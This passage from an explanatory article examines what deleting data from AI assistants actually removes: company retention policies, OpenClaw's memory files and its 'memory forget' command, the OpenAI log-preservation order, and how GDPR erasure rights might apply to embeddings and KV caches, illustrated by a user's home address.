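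| How long does it keep other logs? | Up to 30 days for deleted memories | Up to two years for chats flagged as violating its rules, and seven for their safety scores | 72 hours for temporary chats |

Deleting an account is a separate step. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes it as permanent. Google keeps some information, such as how often someone uses Gemini, until that person deletes their Google account. Anthropic's retention page gives no separate retention period for deleted accounts.

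Deleting a chat generally doesn't undo training that a company has already done on it. Anthropic's undated *How long do you store my data?* is the most explicit about this. Anthropic won't use a deleted chat in future training, but the chat stays in training runs that have already started and in models already trained on it. If a user allows training, Anthropic may also keep de-identified data for up to five years. OpenAI's and Google's help pages are less clear about models trained on a chat before it was deleted, but removing the chat from a database can't change those models' weights.

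### Conversations already under way

The companies say much less about what happens when a user deletes something that the assistant is already using in an open conversation. Google comes closest to addressing this in its help page for Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature, which draws on past chats and connected apps. Google warns that if a user turns the feature off during a chat, Gemini "can still use earlier parts of that chat as context". The page is undated and describes the feature when it was limited to subscribers in the United States.

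A user can also ask Claude to forget something. Anthropic says the change applies to the next conversation but doesn't explain what happens in the current one. OpenAI says deleting a saved memory keeps ChatGPT from using it in "future personalization", without saying whether this includes later replies in the same chat. None of these help pages mentions the KV cache.

Anthropic is more specific about Claude Code, which reads a file of instructions called CLAUDE.md at the start of a session. If the user edits the file during the session, the old text stays in the context at first. Anthropic says the change takes effect when the user compacts the conversation, opens the file with a particular command or starts a new session.

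### Memory in plain files

OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, stores its memory as text files on the user's computer. According to OpenClaw's undated *Memory overview*, the software loads the main files when a session starts. A background process called dreaming later copies useful material from daily notes into the long-term file, MEMORY.md.

The user can open MEMORY.md and delete a line, but a session that has already loaded the file still has the line in its context. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes, sessions now stay open across days unless the user sets a rule for resetting them. Before compaction, the software reminds the agent to save important context to its notes. An agent that still had a deleted address in its context could then write it back into memory.

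The same release introduced the `memory forget` command, which OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* describes. The user selects whole sessions, not individual facts. The software then removes the memories it has traced to those sessions, along with their search entries and embeddings, and keeps a list of forgotten sessions so that later indexing doesn't restore them. If a memory has several sources and the user chooses to forget one, the software deletes the whole memory, whereas the SBU implementation would keep it.

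The command doesn't delete the original transcripts, backups, other agents' copies or paraphrases that the software hasn't traced. Even deleting a session normally leaves an archived transcript. Users can preview what the command would delete, but OpenClaw warns that an empty preview "is not a certificate that no related information remains". The documentation doesn't explain what happens to a session that is still running.

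Suppose the woman at 12 Alder Road used OpenClaw and told it to forget Monday's session. It would delete the address record but probably keep the note about the depot, because it wrote that note on Thursday. Forgetting Thursday's session too would delete the depot note, but also its notes about the bookcase.

If the agent runs on an Anthropic model, her address reaches Anthropic's servers as well as the files on her own computer. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* states that the company deletes within 30 days what developers' software sends to its models, with exceptions for legal duties and violations of its rules.

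### The chats OpenAI had to keep

In May 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including any that users asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as possible evidence. The order covered the free version of ChatGPT and most paid ones, but not the versions for large companies and universities.

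A user who deleted a chat during this period saw it disappear as usual, but OpenAI kept a copy in separate storage. An older version of OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* said only that "recent legal developments" might affect how long the company kept data. The duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI returned to its 30-day deletion schedule, but it kept the chats it had already set aside for the case.

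The order also shows a limit of the counterfactual standard, which applies only to an agent's behavior. ChatGPT could have behaved exactly as if a deleted chat had never taken place while OpenAI still had the full text.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". They make the request to the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. The right applies if at least one of these conditions is met:

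- The controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person objects to the use, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue.
- The controller used the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

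A controller can refuse to erase data it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal duty or public task, for public health, or for legal claims. It can also refuse if erasure would seriously impair archiving in the public interest, research or statistics. The exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU law or the law of an EU member state, so a company facing an order from an American court would more plausibly rely on the exception for legal claims.

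Controllers normally have one month to answer a request and can take two more if it is complex. They must also tell anyone who received the data that it has been erased, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the woman's agent had already sent her order, this duty could extend to the courier, who might still need the address to deliver the bookcase.

Withdrawing consent may not end every use of the address. For users in the EU and the UK, Google relies on consent for Gemini's Memory feature, and mainly on its contract with the user to answer requests. A company with a similar arrangement might have to stop remembering where the woman lives, but could argue that it still needs the address for the delivery she ordered. That argument would fail if she canceled the delivery or chose to collect the bookcase herself.

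The GDPR doesn't apply to people who handle data for purely personal purposes, so it wouldn't govern the woman's own use of OpenClaw at home. It could still apply to the company that supplies the model.

Article 17 covers personal data wherever the controller holds it, so it applies whether a session is a separate store or an activated part of another one. It has no general exception for data that is technically hard to remove.

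### What regulators have said

European regulators have said more about personal data in model weights than in sessions. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models don't store personal data, because training turns text into abstract relationships between tokens. On this view, people can't demand that their data be erased from the weights, but they keep their rights over what users type and what the system produces.

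The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a less sweeping position that December, concluding that models trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case (EDPB, 2024). Enzai's *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models* explains that a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people in its training data or extract their data by querying it. The GDPR doesn't apply to a model that meets this test.

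If a developer used personal data unlawfully, people can request erasure under Article 17 (Velli, 2024). A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* adds that authorities can impose fines, temporarily limit processing, or order the data erased. The EDPB opinion also allows authorities to order a whole model erased in some cases. But if the developer later makes the model truly anonymous, the unlawful training shouldn't make using it unlawful.

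France's regulator, the CNIL, acknowledged in February 2025 that cost or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request about a model. This could matter for requests that would require retraining.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office published a report on AI agents in January 2026, and Spain's data protection agency published guidance on them in February. Both documents treat the organizations that deploy agents as responsible for the personal data those agents use. No authority appears to have decided whether a request for erasure covers the KV cache of a running session.

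### Whether the traces of an address are personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In a 2017 case about an exam candidate, Peter Nowak, the EU's highest court held that information can relate to someone through its content, purpose or effect. It counted both Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments as his personal data.

By this standard, the agent's note "Ten minutes from her home" is almost certainly personal data, because it describes the woman and is stored with her other records. It is less clear whether a request to forget her address also covers the note. She could argue that the note still reveals roughly where she lives, which is what she asked the agent to forget. The company could answer that the note contains no address and that the agent needs the note for the delivery. The company could resolve much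 of her objection by removing the travel time and keeping the name of the depot.

The embedding of "lives at 12 Alder Road" appears to be personal data, even though it is a list of numbers that no person can read. Researchers have reconstructed short texts almost word for word from embeddings, and the company can link this one to her account. The case is weaker if the company has deleted the text and every link to her account, since a street address alone may not identify anyone to whoever holds the embedding. In 2025, the same court held that coded data can be personal for one organization and not for another, depending on whether each can realistically identify the person.

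The cached keys and values for the address are probably personal data too, because the model can use them to print the address and the session is tied to her account. Hamburg's argument that weights are abstract numbers would be much weaker if a company applied it to a cache, because a cache has separate entries for each token of one person's conversation.

The vectors of later tokens are the hardest case, because it may be impossible to recover the address from them. The EDPB's test, which is based on how likely extraction is, could be a guide. According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, the test covers whether someone could single a person out or link data to them. If no realistic attack could recover the address, the company could argue that these vectors no longer contain it.

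The woman could reply that the vectors still affect how the agent treats her, for example by leading it to suggest shops near her home. The court's reasoning about purpose and effect gives her argument some support. Also, the EDPB wrote its test for models trained on many people's data, whereas her agent uses this cache specifically to serve her.

The cache may not matter much, because Anthropic's expires after five minutes or an hour, far sooner than the month a company normally has to answer a request. If the company has removed the address from the context text, it could reasonably let the cache expire instead of building a tool to clear it. But if the text remains, the woman's next message will recreate the same vectors.

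A short delay in deletion can also matter, because the GDPR regulates the use of data as well as its storage. Once the woman withdraws her consent, the company needs another legal basis for any further use of her address, even if the cache will expire within minutes. Before then, the agent could still use the address by sending the order to the courier. No authority appears to have decided whether a company must stop or rerun a session to prevent this.
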